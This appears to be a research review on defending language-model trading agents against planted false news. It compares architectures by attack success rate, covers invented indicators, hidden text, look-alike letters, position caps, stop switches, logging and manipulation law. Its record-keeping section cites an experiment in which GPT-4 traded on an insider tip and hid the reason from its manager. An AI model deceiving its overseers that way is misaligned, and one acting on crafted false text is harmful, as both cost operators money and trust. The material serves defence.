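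Voting was the best defence against attacks meant to cause a sale and the worst against those meant to cause a purchase. On 44.6% of the days when an attacker could cause a purchase, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so one corrupted vote completed the majority. With two corrupted analysts, both attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time. A majority vote among three analysts protects against one corrupted analyst only when the other two agree. Requiring a unanimous vote would stop a single corrupted analyst from starting a trade, but would let it block trades that the other two favour.

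With Qwen3, the ranking changed, and letting analysts revise their reports was the weakest arrangement against false news meant to cause a sale (29%, compared with 4% for voting). All four arrangements did better on average than a single agent against attacks meant to cause a purchase. The figures were 29% to 48% with GPT-4.1, compared with 70% for a single agent, and 60% to 82% with Qwen3, compared with 88%. The change in ranking supports the researchers' conclusion that no architecture is inherently robust.

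### Why the studies seem to disagree

Wang and Saxena's most robust design, in which analysts report upwards, looks much like the arrangement in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* that was weakest against attempts to make GPT-4.1 sell. But in Wang and Saxena's design an aggregator summarises the reports before the trader sees them, while in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* the decision agent reads them directly. The studies also define success differently. Wang and Saxena count any changed action, *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* counts only the action the attacker wanted, and Sua and colleagues measure forecasts and returns.

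The studies also differ in how many analysts read the false text. Wang and Saxena's analysts share one feed, while the other two studies corrupt one source and leave two clean. A coordinator with clean sources can compare the false claim with reports that don't depend on it, but when the analysts share a feed, it can only notice that nothing else supports the claim.

The results agree that a single agent is usually among the easiest to mislead, and that weighing separate evidence before the decision usually helps. Discussion among agents that have read the same false text can spread it. A more detailed ranking of arrangements depends on the model and on whether the attacker wants a purchase or a sale, so an operator should test its own arrangement against both kinds of attack, including on days when the honest analysts disagree.

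### Checking text against prices and other numbers

Market data can contradict some false claims directly:

| Claim | Data to compare |
|---|---|
| A technical indicator has a certain value | The system's own calculation from prices |
| The exchange has halted trading | The exchange's list of halts |
| Traders are buying unusual numbers of options | Options volumes |
| Profit beat forecasts | The company's published figures |
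| Police have arrested the chief executive | None |

Ordinary code, rather than a language model, should make these comparisons. Wang and Saxena's invented indicators changed GPT-5's decision 60% of the time, even though its prompt contained the real ones. Market data can't settle the last claim in the table.

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu and colleagues tested a broader check by giving the Bitcoin agent a summary of recent prices, returns, volatility and unusual movements, along with similar past periods and what followed them. The attack success rate fell from 26.67% to 18.33%, or from 16 of 60 days to 11. The share of retrieved items that were false also fell, from 69.00% to 41.66%.

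Price history may therefore have helped by changing what the agent read, without making it less susceptible to false items. Relative to the share of false items, the attack was slightly more successful with price history than without it. A difference of five days could also be due to chance.

The replayed prices never reacted to the false reports, so any clash between text and market was clearer than it might be in live trading. If other traders believe a hoax, the price moves as it would after true news. Suppose a report has a 10% chance of being true, and that the price would fall within five minutes 90% of the time if it were. The value of a price fall as evidence depends on who else has read the report:

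| Readers of the false report | Chance of a price fall if the report is false | Chance that the report is true, after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 5% | 67% |
| Many traders who believe it | 80% | 11% |

These inputs are invented, but the 2013 Associated Press hoax shows that the second case can happen. An agent that checked the S&P 500 two minutes after the tweet would have found apparent confirmation of the false report.

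The absence of a price move can be more informative. With the first row's figures, a price that stays steady for five minutes lowers the chance that the report is true from 10% to about 1%. This works only if the asset is heavily traded and the trader can wait.

### Protection against cost and delay

Wang and Saxena put the cost of one GPT-4o-mini call at about $0.0005. The table is based on one call per agent in each round and doesn't account for the longer prompts in later steps. Analysts can work at the same time, so the delay depends on how many steps must run in sequence.

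| Arrangement | Calls | Consecutive steps | Cost per decision | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 1 | $0.0005 | 75% |
| Chain | 3 | 3 | $0.0015 | 28% |
| Separate analysts | 5 | 3 | $0.0025 | 9% |
| Debate | 10 | 4 | $0.0050 | 74% |

Separate analysts add no more steps than a chain and gave much better protection in this test. The debate costs twice as much as separate analysts and barely improves on a single agent. Wang and Saxena estimate that frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much per call, so five calls would cost 2.5 to 25 cents. That is little compared with a $16,000 order, so the delay usually matters more. If each step takes five seconds, separate analysts need 15 seconds instead of five, which is acceptable for a daily trader but not for one competing to react first.

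Cost matters more to a company that scores millions of texts. Xu and colleagues reduced it by calling the language model only when the cheaper tools disagreed. In one setting, they sent 17.5% of sentences to the language model, which cut the cost per 1,000 sentences from $0.0288 to $0.0054 and the average delay from 259 to 47 milliseconds. F1 fell from 0.809 to 0.787.

An attacker can exploit this saving. The word list and FinBERT gave the sentence about halved profit similar positive scores, 0.44 and 0.53. If the system treats a gap of up to 0.3 as agreement, it accepts the wrong label and never calls the language model that would have corrected it. Operators could estimate how often this happens by sending the language model a random sample of texts on which the word list and FinBERT agree.

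A safer way for a trading agent to save time is to check only the reports that affect its orders. It can make each decision twice in parallel, with and without the new report, and call the other agents only if the two orders differ.

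## Limiting trades, keeping records and meeting legal duties

Some false reports will pass every filter and cross-check, so an operator also needs to limit how much any one report can change. Wang and Saxena propose capping the change in an agent's position in proportion to a trust score, a number from 0 to 1 for how reliable the report seems. They did not test the idea or suggest a maximum. With an illustrative maximum of 20% of buying power, the rule is:

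- maximum trade = trust score × 20% × buying power

Their test agent had $20,000 of buying power, so a report with a trust score of 0.25 could lead it to trade at most 0.25 × 20% × $20,000 = $1,000 of stock. In their backtest, the agent traded roughly $16,000 of stock on a false item. With the $1,000 limit, a percentage loss as large as the worst in the Emulex hoax would cost about $600 instead of $9,700.

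The cap should apply to how much a report changes a trade, because a limit on order size misses some attacks. In Wang and Saxena's event test, 60 of the 543 changed decisions were planned purchases that a false report cancelled, which left no order to limit. The operator can run each decision with and without the report and limit the difference to $1,000. A planned purchase of $16,000 would then shrink to $15,000 instead of being cancelled.

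To show whether such a cap works, testers should measure how many dollars of trades each false report caused. Attack success rates cannot show this, because an attack counts as a success even if the agent buys only $1,000 of stock when it would otherwise have made no trade.

### What the cap costs on true news

The cap also reduces the profit from true reports. In this table of invented cases, the trust score equals the chance that a report is true, and trading on a true report earns 5%.

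| Trust score | Loss if the report is false | Average result, $16,000 trade | Average result, capped trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | -$400 | -$25 |
| 0.9 | 5% | +$640 | +$144 |
| 0.9 | 50% | -$80 | -$18 |

In the middle row, the cap costs the operator almost $500 per trade on average. That may still be acceptable, because trust scores can be badly wrong and one large loss can wipe out an account.

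As the top row shows, the formula allows small trades that lose money on average. An operator can avoid them by trading only when the trust score exceeds L ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain on a true report and L is the loss on a false one. This threshold is 0.5 when G and L are equal and 0.91 when L is ten times G.

Capping sales is harder to justify. If an agent holds $16,000 of a stock and a true report of fraud arrives, a $1,000 limit leaves it with $15,000 of falling shares. A higher limit for sales would solve this, but it would also let false bad news trigger larger sales.

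### Ten posts, and who sets the score

An attacker can try to get around a per-post limit by repeating a claim in several posts. Ten posts with a trust score of 0.25 would allow $10,000 of trades if each had its own limit. Combining the scores as if the posts were independent would still allow almost $3,800, because the combined score would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94. The limit should therefore cover all unconfirmed reports about a company together. It should also include positions the agent opened in response to earlier reports. Otherwise, the agent could buy $1,000 of stock every day for 16 days.

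The trading model should not set the trust score, because the attacker writes the text the model would judge. A named source and a sense of urgency made false reports more persuasive to GPT-4o-mini, and could also raise its trust in them. Wang and Saxena's example defence calculates the score separately, from market indicators, a table of company names and agreement between sources. Preferably, the score's weights should not be set by the strategy's developers, who may want larger trades, or by the news vendor, which has an interest in rating its own feed highly.

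Even a good trust score will be wrong when someone hijacks a trusted account. The operator should therefore set a maximum that it can afford to lose on a report with a trust score of 1, which is $4,000 in this example.

### Limits the model cannot change

A trading agent may not follow a limit written in its prompt, so loss limits and stop switches need to run in ordinary code between the model and the broker. Wang and Saxena reviewed trading agents and found that none of the seven designs with public code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the model writes the stop-loss as a value in its own report. QuantAgent's released code lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

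Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, describe a system that does have such limits. Nine language-model agents analyse news and propose trades, but code calculates the orders and blocks any that break these rules:

- no position above 20% of the account's value, and no industry sector above 40%
- no purchase without a stop-loss order
- no purchase after a loss of 3% in one day

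A risk-manager agent can reject or shrink an order but cannot approve one that the code has blocked. If that agent does not respond, the system does not trade. A separate program with no language model checks the day's loss every 30 minutes. If the loss has reached 3%, the program cancels open buy orders and sells everything.

The code also limits each purchase so that the account would lose at most 0.5% if the price fell to the stop-loss. For a $100,000 account and a stop 5% below the purchase price, the largest purchase is $500 ÷ 0.05 = $10,000. The actual loss can be much larger if the price jumps past the stop, for example when trading resumes after a halt.

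The system traded a simulated $100,000 account for 102 days in 2026. It returned 5.0% while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 12.4%, and the blocking rules were one of several reasons it held fewer shares than the model's output called for. The program that sells everything was never triggered. In a separate backtest covering 2015 to 2026, the rules reduced the median largest fall from 37% to 28% across 50 random ways of choosing stocks. This is good evidence that the rules limit ordinary losses, but neither test included a well-made false report.

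### Stop trading or sell?

Wang and Saxena also used their simulated market to test what happens when many agents reach their limits at the same time. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each fall followed either the fake report of an SEC investigation or a large sale by someone else, which was modelled on the 2010 flash crash.

| Control | Fake headline | Large outside sale |
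|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange trading pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Each agent stops after losing 3% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| All agents stop for ten minutes after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Stopping worked much better than selling. When agents sold automatically at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of the 450 shocks, because each round of selling triggered more agents' limits.

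Stopping did not hurt investors when the bad news was true either. When the stock's real value fell by 8%, agents without controls sold so much that their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. In this simulation, however, other traders reliably buy whenever the price drops below the stock's real value. The agents also all decide on the same four-minute cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the fake headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents.

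A broker that serves thousands of agents should therefore stop them from trading instead of selling their shares. The owner of one small account can do either, because its sales barely move the price. Selling limits the loss if the news is true, while stopping avoids a sale at the lowest price if the news is a hoax.

Stop switches also cause false alarms. In a calm market, the ten-minute stop interrupted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times per hour, which adds up to about 40 minutes of a 6.5-hour trading day. Gemini agents, which trade more on small falls, would have been stopped for about 40% of the day. A less sensitive trigger cut the DeepSeek figure to 0.2 stops per hour and still kept the fall close to its size without agents.

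### Human approval and exchange halts

A person who approves each trade can stop one based on a false report, but only by checking something the agent did not. An approval screen that shows only the agent's summary and a button makes it easy to agree without checking. Ren and colleagues cite a warning that this automation bias weakens human sign-off, and they recommend directing reviewers to the underlying records. The screen should show the original report, its source, any confirmation and what the agent would have done without the report.

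Approving every small order would soon become routine. Wang and Saxena suggest requiring two independent signals to support an order only when it is large or urgent. If nobody responds in time, the order should lapse, because an attacker can post at night, when nobody may be available to respond.

Exchanges offer less protection than their rules suggest. US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, typically 5% either side of its average over the previous five minutes. In 300 simulated runs with the fake headline, the pause never started because the agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The market-wide halt requires a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which fell only 1% after the Associated Press hoax, and rises such as the tariff rally do not trigger it.

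### Why a small loss is hard to notice

Suppose a strategy's daily return typically varies by 1 percentage point, and false posts lower it by 0.02 points a day, or about 5% a year. To distinguish that loss from chance at the usual standard of two standard errors, an operator would need:

- days needed = (2 × 1 ÷ 0.02)² = 10,000, or about 40 years of trading

Many attacks do less damage than that. The typical successful attack in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* caused no loss, and Ren and colleagues point out that a review triggered only by losses would miss such attacks.

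An operator can find these attacks much sooner by running a second copy of the agent that reads only verified sources and comparing the two sets of orders. The differences show which orders depended on unverified text. The operator can also list every unconfirmed claim that changed an order and check it the next day. An account that supplied several claims nobody confirmed deserves investigation, even if the trades made money.

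### Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

Ren and colleagues propose a simple test of an agent's records: can a reviewer reconstruct one decision from them alone? None of the studies they reviewed records everything this requires. For text attacks, the most useful records are:

| Record | What a reviewer can find |
|---|---|
| Raw text with its character codes, and the text as displayed | Look-alike letters and hidden text |
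| Source, address and arrival time | Whether the claimed source published the report, and who had it first |
| Model version, prompt and settings | Whether a software change explains the decision |
| Sentiment score, trust score and ticker | Which step the text misled |
| Stored beliefs that the agent read | Later orders that relied on the same report |
| Planned order, limits applied, approval and broker's confirmation | What the report changed and what the agent actually traded |

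The agent's explanation of a trade can suggest what to investigate, but it doesn't prove why the agent made the trade. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, traded on an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the reason from its manager.

Rerunning a decision gives better evidence, but one rerun is not enough. In tests of tool-using agents that Ren and colleagues cite, frontier models repeated the same decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. A reviewer should therefore run the decision perhaps 20 times with the suspect text and 20 times without it. If the agent buys in 18 of the runs with the text and two of the runs without it, the text almost certainly influenced the order. The expense is modest, since Feng and colleagues paid $19 for a 50-call replay of their system.

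Teams of agents are harder to investigate. On a general benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the step that caused the failure in only 14.2%. To trace a claim themselves, reviewers need a record of each message between agents.

Someone who can edit the log can hide an attack. US brokers that keep electronic records must either store them in a form that cannot be overwritten or keep an audit trail that allows altered records to be restored. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it does not list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. Ren and colleagues conclude that neither rule settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved text and memory.

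### What to do after a suspected attack

1. **Stop.** Block new orders, cancel open ones and prevent the agent from writing to its memory. Decide separately whether to sell existing positions, because the false report may still be distorting the price.
2. **Preserve.** Copy the raw text, the page as displayed, the agent's memory and the broker's records before anyone restarts or cleans the system. Save the post and account details immediately, since the poster may delete them.
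3. **Replay with clean text.** Remove the suspect item and anything the agent derived from it, then rerun every decision made since it arrived.
4. **Report.** Tell the broker, the news vendor or platform, and the regulator, giving exact times and the original character codes.

The third step has to trace the false claim to its source and identify the later decisions that relied on it. In Ren and colleagues' invented Nvidia example, the reviewer traces a loss on day 9 to an altered headline and then finds both purchases that relied on it. The reviewer leaves a bond trade on day 4 alone because it did not rely on the headline. The broker's statement also shows 2,800 shares, while the agent's own count was 3,000, an error that would have distorted later orders.

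The operator should delete or quarantine the false belief before restarting. Wang and Saxena also recommend temporarily borrowing less and tightening the confirmation rules.

Article 16 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires firms that arrange or execute trades to report suspected manipulation without delay. US brokers must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more within 30 days of detecting them.

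### When a false post is market manipulation

A false post can break the law even if it doesn't move prices. The main rules differ most in what a prosecutor or regulator must prove about the poster's state of mind.

| Rule | What it forbids | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 10b-5, for securities | Schemes to defraud, untrue or misleading statements of important facts, and practices that deceive, in connection with a purchase or sale | Intent to deceive; lower courts generally accept recklessness |
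| US Rule 180.1, for commodities, futures and swaps | Similar conduct, attempts at it, and false reports about market conditions that tend to affect a commodity's price | Intent or recklessness |
| Articles 12 and 15 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation | Manipulation and attempts at it, including spreading information likely to give false signals about price, supply or demand | For false information, the person knew or ought to have known it was false |

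Under Rule 10b-5, a person can be liable for lying without making a trade. The US Supreme Court held in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) that someone who knowingly passes on another person's false statement, intending to defraud, can also be liable. This can apply to accounts that repeat a hoax someone else wrote.

The EU standard can apply to people who were only careless. In 2016, Bloomberg News published headlines based on a fake press release about the French construction company Vinci, whose shares briefly fell by about 18%. France's markets regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019 for failing to check the release, and an appeal court later reduced the fine to €3 million.

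Article 12 also covers manipulating the calculation of a benchmark. A sentiment index may count as a benchmark if it determines the value of a financial product, as the index behind VanEck's fund does. Flooding such an index with false posts could then be manipulation even if no post mentions a price.

### Can text deceive a machine?

An ordinary false report raises no special legal problem, because people can read it too. Text that only a program reads, or that only a program misreads, is a harder case, and no court appears to have ruled on such text aimed at a trading model.

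Part of Rule 10b-5 refers to fraud or deceit "upon any person", so a defendant could argue that nobody was deceived because a language model is not a person. The obvious reply is that the operator relied on the model's output and lost money because of it. Hidden text about invented layoffs is also an untrue statement of an important fact, whoever reads it.

Look-alike letters are harder to prosecute than hidden lies, because they make a program miss a true headline without stating anything false. A US appeals court drew a similar distinction in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a case about a hacker who traded on stolen results. It held that lying about one's identity to get into a computer is deceptive, but doubted whether exploiting a weakness in the computer's code is deceptive too. A court might still treat look-alike letters as part of a scheme to defraud.

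Courts have ruled both ways on traders whose orders exploited other firms' algorithms. In 2017, a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, who had placed large orders he meant to cancel and so misled firms that traded by algorithm. In 2012, Norway's Supreme Court acquitted two day traders who had worked out how a broker's program would react to their small trades. Their orders were genuine, so the ruling offers little help to someone who hides text or invents reports. It is more helpful to someone who predicts a program's mistakes and trades on them.

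The EU wording fits machine readers better because Article 12 does not require a person to have read anything. It covers behaviour that is likely to give false or misleading signals, and any "form of deception or contrivance" that affects the price.

Wording chosen only to raise a score is unlikely to break these rules if the statement is true, as when a company writes "sales were 8% lower" instead of "sales declined 8%". Leaving out bad news is riskier. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that private investors cannot sue over pure silence under the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, but they can sue if an omission makes something the company did say misleading.

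### How regulators prove intent

Posters rarely admit that they meant to deceive, so investigators look for evidence of intent in what they did before and after posting. Robert Murray's conduct in 2016, for example, is hard to explain innocently. He bought options on the fitness company Fitbit minutes before a fake takeover offer appeared in the SEC's filing system, then sold them for a profit of about $3,100. The SEC alleged that he had researched how it traced earlier false filers and had disguised his location.

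Regulators can bring a case even if the manipulator makes little or no profit. In 2015, the SEC charged James Craig, a Scottish trader, over false tweets from accounts that imitated two well-known research firms. Shares of one company named in the tweets fell 28% and shares of another fell 16%, but the SEC described his attempts to profit as largely unsuccessful.

Crafted text can leave evidence of intent. A folder of drafts scored one after another with FinBERT, or an invisible sentence about layoffs, is harder to explain than a careless rumour. At Coscia's trial, the programmer who had built his trading software testified about what Coscia had asked for. Records of prompts and tests could be similar evidence against someone who used a language model.

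Intent is much harder to prove when a program learns to manipulate by itself, the situation Byrd's simulation was designed to explore. If the owner told the program only to make a profit, a US regulator would have to show at least that the owner recklessly ignored what the program was doing. The EU's "ought to have known" test for false information is easier for a regulator to meet, especially if the owner never reviewed the program's posts.

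### Duties on firms that trade automatically

The rules on automated trading require many of the limits that research designs lack. SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes, and to control those checks themselves. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, when Knight Capital paid $12 million after faulty software lost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

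In the EU, Article 17 of the MiFID II directive requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to set trading limits and prevent their systems from contributing to market abuse. The detailed standards also require automatic surveillance for manipulation, alerts within five seconds of a problem, and a switch that can cancel all open orders.

These duties fall mainly on firms, so a private customer who uses a trading agent usually relies on the broker's controls. Those controls do not check whether news is true. A $16,000 order based on a false report of an arrest passes if the customer has the money and the size looks normal, so the agent's operator still needs limits tied to the report behind the order.

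### What regulators said about agents in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have so far mostly applied existing duties to trading agents. Ren and colleagues summarise the main statements:

- In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned about agents acting beyond a user's authority or intent. It expects testing, monitoring and human oversight.
- In February 2026, the EU markets regulator ESMA said firms remain fully responsible for algorithms they obtain from others.
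- In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models, but left agents outside its scope.
- In the same month, the Bank of England described plans to simulate how agents might all trade in the same direction during a crisis.

Wang and Saxena report that in June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by trading agents. They also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either stop switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

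Ren and colleagues list no expectation that sets a standard for checking whether news is true before an agent trades on it. They also found no text that prescribes a record format for agents or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its decisions. A firm that wants to show it acted responsibly therefore has to choose its own limits and records and be able to justify them.
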